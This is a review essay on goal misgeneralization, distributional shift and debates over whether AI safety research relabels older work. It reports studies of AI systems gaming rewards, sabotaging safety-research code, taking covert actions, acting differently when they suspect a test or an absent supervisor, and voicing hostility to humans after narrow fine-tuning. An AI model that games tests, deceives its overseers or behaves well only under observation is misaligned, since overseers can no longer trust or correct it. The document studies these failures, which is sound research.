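Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin in random places. It still jumped and dodged as well as before, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

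Scores alone would have made this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. But the coin often lies in the way of a player running right, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The paper attributes the small difference to the trained agent's better record at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to an agent they had trained the same way, its reward hardly changed.

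The lava result is a failure of capability, because an agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps is not achieving anything an observer could plausibly call its goal. CoinRun is much better evidence of a goal that failed to carry over, partly because of how the agents were trained. An agent trained on a single layout can succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves, which is useless once the bridge shifts, but one trained on 100,000 levels has to learn general skills. According to Langosco and colleagues, this kind of failure can occur only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills, yet uniform in whatever would distinguish the intended goal from its substitute.

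They tested several other substitutes:

- Mice that always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and took the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is an error depends on what the designers meant, which the reward had never settled.
- An agent earned points for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Where keys were twice as common as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

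Varied training removes the problem if it varies the right feature. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the CoinRun agent went after the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. The maze needed more variation, and the mice kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. In each case, the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the ambiguity.

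These results also weaken an argument in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Leike and colleagues distinguish robustness problems, where the reward is right but hard to obtain, from specification problems, where the reward omits something people want. They suggest prioritizing specification, because any agent gains reward by becoming more robust and so has an incentive to fix robustness problems itself. CoinRun is a robustness problem by their definition, but an agent that has learned to run right has no incentive to fix it, because by its own standard it gains nothing from turning back for a coin.

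### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

The CoinRun agent might have the right goal, reaching the coin, but false beliefs about where the coin is. Langosco and colleagues write in their introduction that such an agent might not recognize the coin in an unfamiliar place. On this reading, the case fits the classification in *Concrete Problems*.

An agent's choices alone cannot show which of the two readings is correct. In standard decision theory, choices depend only on the probability of each possible result multiplied by its value. An agent that sees a 90% chance of a coin worth 10 points therefore acts the same as one that sees a 45% chance of a coin worth 20, since both value the spot at 9 points. Readers commenting on *2-D Robustness* raise a related result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, that behavior cannot be split into a goal and a level of competence without further assumptions.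 For example, a planner that makes mistakes looks the same as a perfect planner with unusual preferences.

The reply in the same discussion is that people can usually learn more by retraining a system slightly, changing its instructions or altering its surroundings, and seeing which explanation still fits. Langosco and colleagues did something like this by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent that was seeking the wall, or that expected the coin beside it, should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

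But the same experiment makes it hard to say that the agent had a single goal. The agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how good a situation is. The second part gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. So the two parts of the network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

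The bot with the wrong order provides other evidence. If the agent had only been mistaken about the order, a few penalties should have corrected it, but it kept following the bot. It may still have been bad at learning from penalties, since the bot had always been right in training. Shah and colleagues' definition deals with this ambiguity through a practical test. If a little tuning would get the system to do the intended task, it had the skill and the goal was at fault. They call this account of capability provisional, and "a little" has no exact meaning.

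Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. It compares how probable a system's path would be if an agent pursuing some goal had produced it with how probable it would be if a "device" had, meaning a fixed rule that reacts to what lies directly ahead. They generated paths by hand in a small grid to imitate each kind of failure. The test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced the path to the goal's old position, but only about 7% for the path of a policy that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for anything much larger than this grid, so they identified the failure in CoinRun by watching the agent.

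Some researchers doubted that the two kinds of robustness were worth distinguishing. Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, commented on Hubinger's terminology post that he expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, with no clear divide between the two. Two years later he led the paper that defined goal misgeneralization. Another reviewer of the post objected that "performs well" outside the training distribution means little without limits on what the new distribution may be, which is the difficulty that Ben-David's theorems show.

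The distinction between goal and belief is weakest when researchers have observed only a single failure. It is more useful when they can intervene several times and one description keeps predicting the results. The distinction disappears in Alice's case, because her assistant's wrong goal is a false belief about what she wants. For systems that learn their goals from people, as the Institute expected, correcting the belief corrects the goal.

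### Is it shortcut learning?

Machine learning researchers had named the cause of these failures before the CoinRun experiments. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and others described shortcut learning, in which a network adopts a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. The same year, Alexander D'Amour and others used "underspecification" for training that allows several equally good solutions. The network in the tank story would have been an example of both.

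Shah and colleagues accept the overlap and list image classifiers among their examples. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another, meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays, relied on signs of which hospital had taken the picture. For a third, researchers deliberately chose training pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow, and the classifier then called any animal in snow a wolf. Saying that these systems had the goals of detecting rulers, hospitals and snow adds nothing to the explanation and doesn't suggest a different fix. Langosco and colleagues concede that capabilities and goals are hard to separate in a classifier.

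The vocabulary is more useful for systems that act over many steps. When a classifier that relies on snow mislabels an image, the error does not help it make the next one. An agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to get past obstacles that would otherwise have limited the damage.

An agent's own success can also cause the shift that exposes its goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns points for apples and loses points when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200. It destroyed the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples, though its training had never directly rewarded collecting shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly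 like one trained on 200-step episodes.

In another game, the agent chops trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer there are. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down nearly all the trees, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test, and its own improvement changed the distribution.

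These cases still arise through the mechanism that shortcut learning describes, in which a system learns a rule that matches the intended one only on the training data. The older remedies, such as varied training or a search for relations that hold in every environment, would also be the first to try. The idea of a wrong goal adds a prediction that can't be drawn from a list of the features the system relies on, namely that after the shift it will overcome new obstacles to pursue that same goal.

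Shah and colleagues point out that they built many of their examples to show this effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. Their most alarming case is a thought experiment about a model that has an undesired goal and understands it is being tested. During the test, it behaves exactly like a model with the right goal, so training that depends only on behavior cannot favor one over the other.

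### Evidence from language models

Shah and colleagues included two early language models, one of which was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They showed Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher asked the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was and answered 8 after the user told it. It could do the arithmetic, but its behavior fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

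The second case, OpenAI's InstructGPT, is less clear. The company had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when the answer could cause harm, because most of its training questions were innocent. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training signal may itself have favored such advice. If so, the goal did not misgeneralize.

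In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. This is not goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it, because the training examples were bad, but it shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far outside that task. The broad effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the assistant's code was just as insecure, so the code alone did not determine what the model learned.

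In November 2025, a group at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to do things nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

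The study's attempt to correct the misbehavior is its closest parallel to the split between skills and goals. The researchers gave the model standard safety training on conversations, with human preferences as the signal. The signal was sound and the model kept its skills, but its good behavior in conversations did not carry over to longer tasks, where it worked as an agent and still misbehaved. More varied safety training helped. So did telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which removed most of the wider misbehavior even though the model cheated as much as before. As with the computer security class, changing the stated reason for an act changed what the model learned from doing it.

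A September 2025 test by Apollo Research and OpenAI was more encouraging, because most of what the models learned carried over to new situations. Bronson Schoen and others trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult, before acting, a set of principles against covert actions such as withholding or distorting information. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

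But the trained o3 and o4-mini models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of a test, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement. Much of the evidence fits both "never act covertly" and "never act covertly during a test", and an evaluation cannot distinguish the two if the model recognizes it as a test. The Gridworlds suite had included a simple version of this problem in 2017. One of its environments punished a shortcut only when a supervisor was present, so both algorithms learned to take it whenever the supervisor was away.

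## Was the safety framing a new name for old work?

Most of the methods that Amodei and colleagues reviewed for distributional shift came from statistics and econometrics, and several were decades old. A skeptic could therefore say that the 2016 agendas only renamed an established research topic.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of AI safety research in general. They write that work by safety teams or famous safety researchers often counts as safety research by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary paper on making AI more capable. They also warn of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. Nine of the twelve authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism comes from within the field.

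They complain that some safety research duplicates work on general capability. A skeptic would need other evidence to show that the 2016 agendas duplicated older research on dataset shift. The skeptic might be making any of four independent claims: that the problem was the same, that the methods were the same, that the agendas denied earlier researchers credit, or that the safety label brought money and prestige to ordinary research.

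### One problem with many names

The problem was largely the same. Amodei and colleagues describe a system trained on one distribution, p₀, and tested on another, p*, which the 2009 volume had called dataset shift. Their second aim, that a system should recognize its own failures, was also old, since Chow's rule for declining to answer dates from 1970. Amodei and colleagues point to change detection, anomaly detection, hypothesis testing, transfer learning and other relevant areas in a single sentence with 15 citations.

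In 2021 Jingkang Yang and others released a survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that brings five topics into one framework: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, outlier detection and out-of-distribution detection. They observe that the five share goals but developed in isolation, and that subtle differences in their definitions confuse readers.

Dietterich's stream insect example shows how small the differences between novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection can be. In novelty detection, a program only has to detect that a twig is unlike the insects in its training data. In open-set recognition, it must also sort the insects into their groups. In outlier detection, the program has no separate training set and looks for twigs in the collection of images it already has.

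A more important difference is the treatment of inputs from unknown classes. Boult and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, accept that machine learning has a very long history of rejecting uncertain inputs and of using a "garbage" class for inputs of no interest. They argue that neither is enough, because "uncertain is not unknown". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, describes a clear example from Dietterich's group. The group trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and then tested them on examples from classes absent from the training data. Forests with more training data assigned the new examples to the old classes with higher confidence, so Chow's rule, which rejects only low-confidence inputs, would have missed these errors.

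The long history of research on rejection therefore doesn't justify dismissing the agendas' problem as old work. But open-set recognition deals with exactly this kind of error, and researchers had formally defined it three years before the agendas appeared.

### Old methods

The methods were mostly old as well. The main novelty in the technical review was Steinhardt and Liang's method for estimating risk without labels, which itself extended an idea from 1979. MIRI's agenda also started from existing frameworks.

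Varied training data has been the most successful remedy since then, and it also owes little to safety research, because developers would collect such data anyway to make a better product.

This shows that the agendas did not introduce new techniques, and Amodei and colleagues had not claimed that they did. An old method may also not have reached the people who need it. Machine learning researchers, for example, had barely explored partially specified models.

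### Credit to earlier researchers

The claim about credit is the weakest of the four. Amodei and colleagues write that there is "a sizable body of prior work" on distributional shift and safe exploration, and that they therefore review it at length. By contrast, they found less earlier research on reward hacking and side effects, and took a more exploratory approach to those topics. Their introduction also credits machine learning researchers with a "large and diverse literature" on robustness and other issues related to accidents.

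"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not claim to have invented AI safety. Its section on related efforts mentions a proposal from more than twenty years earlier that researchers look for ways to formalize Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humans. It also notes that engineers had formally verified the aircraft collision avoidance system used in the United States.

A weaker complaint still holds, because readers who took the review for a complete survey would not have learned from it about the works it left out. Some readers did treat it as a survey. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) write that Amodei and colleagues surveyed and classified 170 papers, which is the number of entries in the review's bibliography. Amodei and colleagues had warned that the review was incomplete, but the warning did not tell readers whose work was missing.

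### A grant for anomaly detection

One grant helps test the claim about money. The Future of Life Institute awarded Dietterich $200,000 for a project on anomaly detection, through a safety program funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The activities Kumar lists begin in September 2015, nine months before *Concrete Problems*, so this agenda cannot have attracted the money, but the safety label was already in use.

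Dietterich's group had been doing this research before the grant. In 2013 it used 19 existing datasets to build test problems for anomaly detectors, varying how rare the anomalies were, how hard they were to tell from ordinary cases and how closely they clustered. Under the grant, the group rebuilt these tests, partly because reviewers had criticized a draft of a journal paper.

A revised version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) compares eight detectors on such tests. The best, Isolation Forest, typically ranked an anomaly above an ordinary case about 75% of the time. Most detectors did only slightly better than a trivial one that measures how far each case lies from the average. The choice of dataset affected the results more than the choice of detector, so a researcher could make a favorite method win by picking suitable datasets.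 The work is useful, but nothing in it depends on a concern with safety, so a skeptic could fairly call it ordinary research with a new sponsor.

The project's stated aim was less ordinary. According to the Future of Life Institute's grant summary, *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, a system should first make sure that its actions avoid unsafe outcomes and only then maximize utility. Some later work followed this aim. In 2018 the group presented a way to set a detector's alarm threshold so that it catches a chosen share of unfamiliar objects, such as 99%, without labelled examples of them.

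The method needs a large unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of how many objects in it are unfamiliar. Suppose the sample comes from cars on highways and 10% of the objects are unfamiliar. At a certain threshold, the detector raises no alarm for 90% of familiar objects and 81.1% of all objects in the sample. Familiar objects make up 90% of the sample, so the ones that raise no alarm make up 81% of it. The remaining 0.1% of the sample must be unfamiliar objects that raise no alarm. They are 1% of all the unfamiliar objects, so the detector catches the other 99%.

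If the group had overestimated the share of unfamiliar objects as 20%, the same calculation would have given an estimated miss rate of 45.5%, and the group would have chosen a more cautious threshold. Overestimating the share therefore causes extra false alarms rather than missed objects. The guarantee still requires a representative sample, so it can fail if the cars later drive where other kinds of unfamiliar object are common.

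The later method's arithmetic resembles that of older methods for label shift, but its standard of success is different. It limits how many anomalies a system misses, whereas Emmott and colleagues had scored detectors on how well they ranked anomalies. The grant thus supported work that continued earlier research but also changed its direction. One grant cannot show how common either result was, or whether another sponsor would have paid for the same work. Ren and colleagues list "optimizing grant applications" among the causes of safetywashing but give no figures on how often it happens.

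### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

Ren and colleagues measured whether safety benchmarks test anything besides general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, a weighted sum whose weights spread the models as far apart as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. The correlation can range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are identical.

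The study treats a safety benchmark's correlation with capability as low if it is below 40%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The study measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet for image classifiers, and by accuracy on a test of general knowledge for calibration in language models.

| Safety property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
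|---|---|---|
| Calibration of language models | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Calibration of language models | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration of image classifiers | Root mean square calibration error | 15.2% |
| Calibration of image classifiers | Brier score | 98.5% |
| Robustness to difficult natural photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Robustness to images altered by an attacker | Projected gradient descent | −41.8% |

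The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score adds a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose model A is right 85% of the time and always gives 99% confidence, while model B is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. In the simplest version of the score, where lower is better, A gets (0.99 − 0.85)² + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.15, and B gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A scores better, although B is perfectly calibrated and 15 in 100 of A's answers are silent failures. A company could therefore train a more accurate model, report a better Brier score and present this as progress on calibration. The calibration error omits the added term and correctly ranks B ahead of A.

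ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, is the benchmark closest to distributional shift. Basart and Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, created it with Steinhardt and others, so the paper's criticism applies to their own work too. They think that such benchmarks may have measured something distinct in earlier models, but ImageNet-A now ranks models in almost the same order as ordinary accuracy does.

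These results fit the two aims of *Concrete Problems* surprisingly well. Performance on unfamiliar data correlated with general capability, so a safety label adds little there. Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, did not, so research on it may achieve something that larger models would not bring by themselves. But the calibration tests used ordinary test questions and photographs, and a model that is calibrated on those may not be calibrated after a shift. The sample is also small. Even if the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 20% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −20% to 55%, and eight of them belong to a single family, Qwen 1.5. Ren and colleagues also left out anomaly detection because it lacked well-established benchmarks.

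They add that good habits among researchers do not reliably prevent the problem. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed measures of robustness to blurred and otherwise corrupted images that controlled for a model's general accuracy, but later researchers drifted toward measures that did not. Suppose an older classifier makes errors on 24% of clear pictures and 50% of blurred ones, and a newer one on 10% and 40%. The newer classifier makes fewer errors on blurred pictures, but blurring raises its error rate by 30 percentage points and the older one's by only 26, so the newer one is less robust if robustness is measured by that increase.

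Ren and colleagues are also skeptical of the distinction between goals and capabilities. They include goal misgeneralization among the "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research, and report that scores on two popular tests, which measure whether people or other models like a model's answers, correlate with capability at 78.7% and 62.1%. These correlations are not evidence about goal misgeneralization, because a model's popularity in ordinary conversation is a poor guide to which goal it would pursue after a shift. Their results also include some evidence for the distinction, since more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and avoiding this behavior.

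A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with capability. A car that recognizes more pedestrians is safer, even if its developers only wanted a better product. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave such properties to improve with scale and work on those that will not. Their correlations are also no guide to whether a topic is old. Meteorologists were already measuring the calibration of their forecasts in 1950, when Glenn Brier published the Brier score, yet good calibration is still distinct from capability.

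### What safety engineers found missing

Other critics think the agendas borrowed too little from older research, by which they mean safety engineering rather than statistics. Safety engineering is the study of accidents in fields such as aviation.

Raji and Dobbe compared three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* with real failures. Distributional shift was not one of the three, but it plays a part in their cases. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck because the system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The system failed silently, without giving a warning or braking, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also blamed the driver's overreliance on automation and Tesla's inadequate checks that drivers stayed engaged.

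In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and its human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior afterward but rarely did, which the National Transportation Safety Board attributed to the company's "inadequate safety culture."

These cases expose a weakness in the 2016 agendas' shared proposal that a system ask a human for help when it meets a situation it can't handle. A person who has watched a machine work well for hours may not be ready to take over. A better detector would have helped the Tesla driver only if he had understood the alarm and reacted in time. Amodei and colleagues note that there may be no time to ask, but they do not consider that the person may have stopped paying attention.

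Raji and Dobbe's medical case is an example of distributional shift, though they discuss it as a problem of oversight. A cancer center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. In 2018 a new drug proved very effective against tumors with a particular mutation, wherever in the body they grew, and doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer. Only four of the 55 patients in the trial results had lung cancer, and Watson did not change its recommendations on the basis of those four cases. The best treatment for the same patient had changed, which is concept drift. Any oncologist who had read the new guidelines knew about the change, so detecting it would not have required statistics.

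Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, draw general lessons from real accidents, and consult everyone a system affects instead of only its designers. Their evidence is a handful of well-known failures chosen to illustrate the argument. It shows that technical and organizational causes can combine, but not how often either kind is decisive.

In 2023 the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf made a related criticism, arguing that AI researchers tend to confuse safety with whether a system does what people intend. She proposed assessing each system within an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which it is supposed to work. This would turn part of the problem of distributional shift into a check against a written specification. For example, a delivery robot approved only for dry streets should stop when it snows, whether or not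 its network classifies the snow as unusual. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites *Concrete Problems* and Raji and Dobbe's response alongside research on aviation, hospital care and accidents in complex systems. Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer, returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

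Amodei and colleagues knew of engineers' work on the safety of physical systems, but thought that its most impressive method, formal verification, was often infeasible for modern machine learning. That explains why they did not rely on verification, but not why they said so little about operators, managers and regulators. This criticism applies less to Varshney, whose agenda of the same year began from safety engineering and recommended audits.

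### What a shared label achieved

A defender of the safety framing can accept that the problem and methods were old and still argue that a common label helped. Researchers in anomaly detection, domain adaptation and cautious planning had worked on parts of the same problem under different names. A common label could help them combine their results and agree on what a solution should achieve.

There is some evidence that the safety framing brought separate lines of research together. In June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems* appeared, a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" covered domain adaptation, attacks on classifiers, planning that avoids large losses, and guarantees for learned behavior. Kumar reports that Dietterich saw a research community "coalescing nicely" around these questions. A few weeks earlier, Dietterich and his colleague Alan Fern had given a talk on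 explaining uncertainty in a series of meetings at MIRI. But Dietterich had an interest in the community's success, and the workshop's title used "reliable", not "safe". The timing also suggests that *Concrete Problems* joined a movement that was already under way.

The claim about new standards of success has better support, because the 2018 method for unfamiliar objects comes with a guaranteed limit on how many of them a system misses. But the idea had precedents. KWIK learning had ruled out wrong answers since 2008, and Boult and colleagues note that some open-set methods already had proven limits on the risk from unknown classes.

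The safety label may not have fully joined research on distributional shift with AI safety. Nine years after *Concrete Problems*, Liu and colleagues found that researchers still discussed the connection as an informal analogy and had not worked out how the definitions were related mathematically. They looked for two kinds of formal connection. In one, a method for a certain type of shift also serves a safety goal. In the other, the shift and the safety issue reduce to each other, so methods for either can be adapted to both.

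Their example of a two-way connection is data pruning, which is training on a small part of a dataset in the hope of doing as well as with all of it. Suppose a dataset has 900 easy pictures and 100 hard ones, and a developer keeps 100 of each. The smaller set is now the training distribution, but the model has to do well on the full set. Shimodaira's importance weighting would therefore give each easy picture a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each hard one a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

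The mathematics is sound, but its connection to safety is weak. Liu and colleagues count pruning as a safety issue because it lets researchers with less computing power study advanced models, and some of those researchers may then find dangers. By that standard, almost anything that makes AI research cheaper is safety research. Ren and colleagues object to this kind of labelling.

The complaint about informal analogies also applies less to *Concrete Problems* than to looser uses of the term "distributional shift". Amodei and colleagues defined their safety problem as a difference between the training distribution p₀ and the test distribution p*, which is dataset shift by definition. They left the step from prediction errors to harm informal and used examples such as the power grid to make it plausible.
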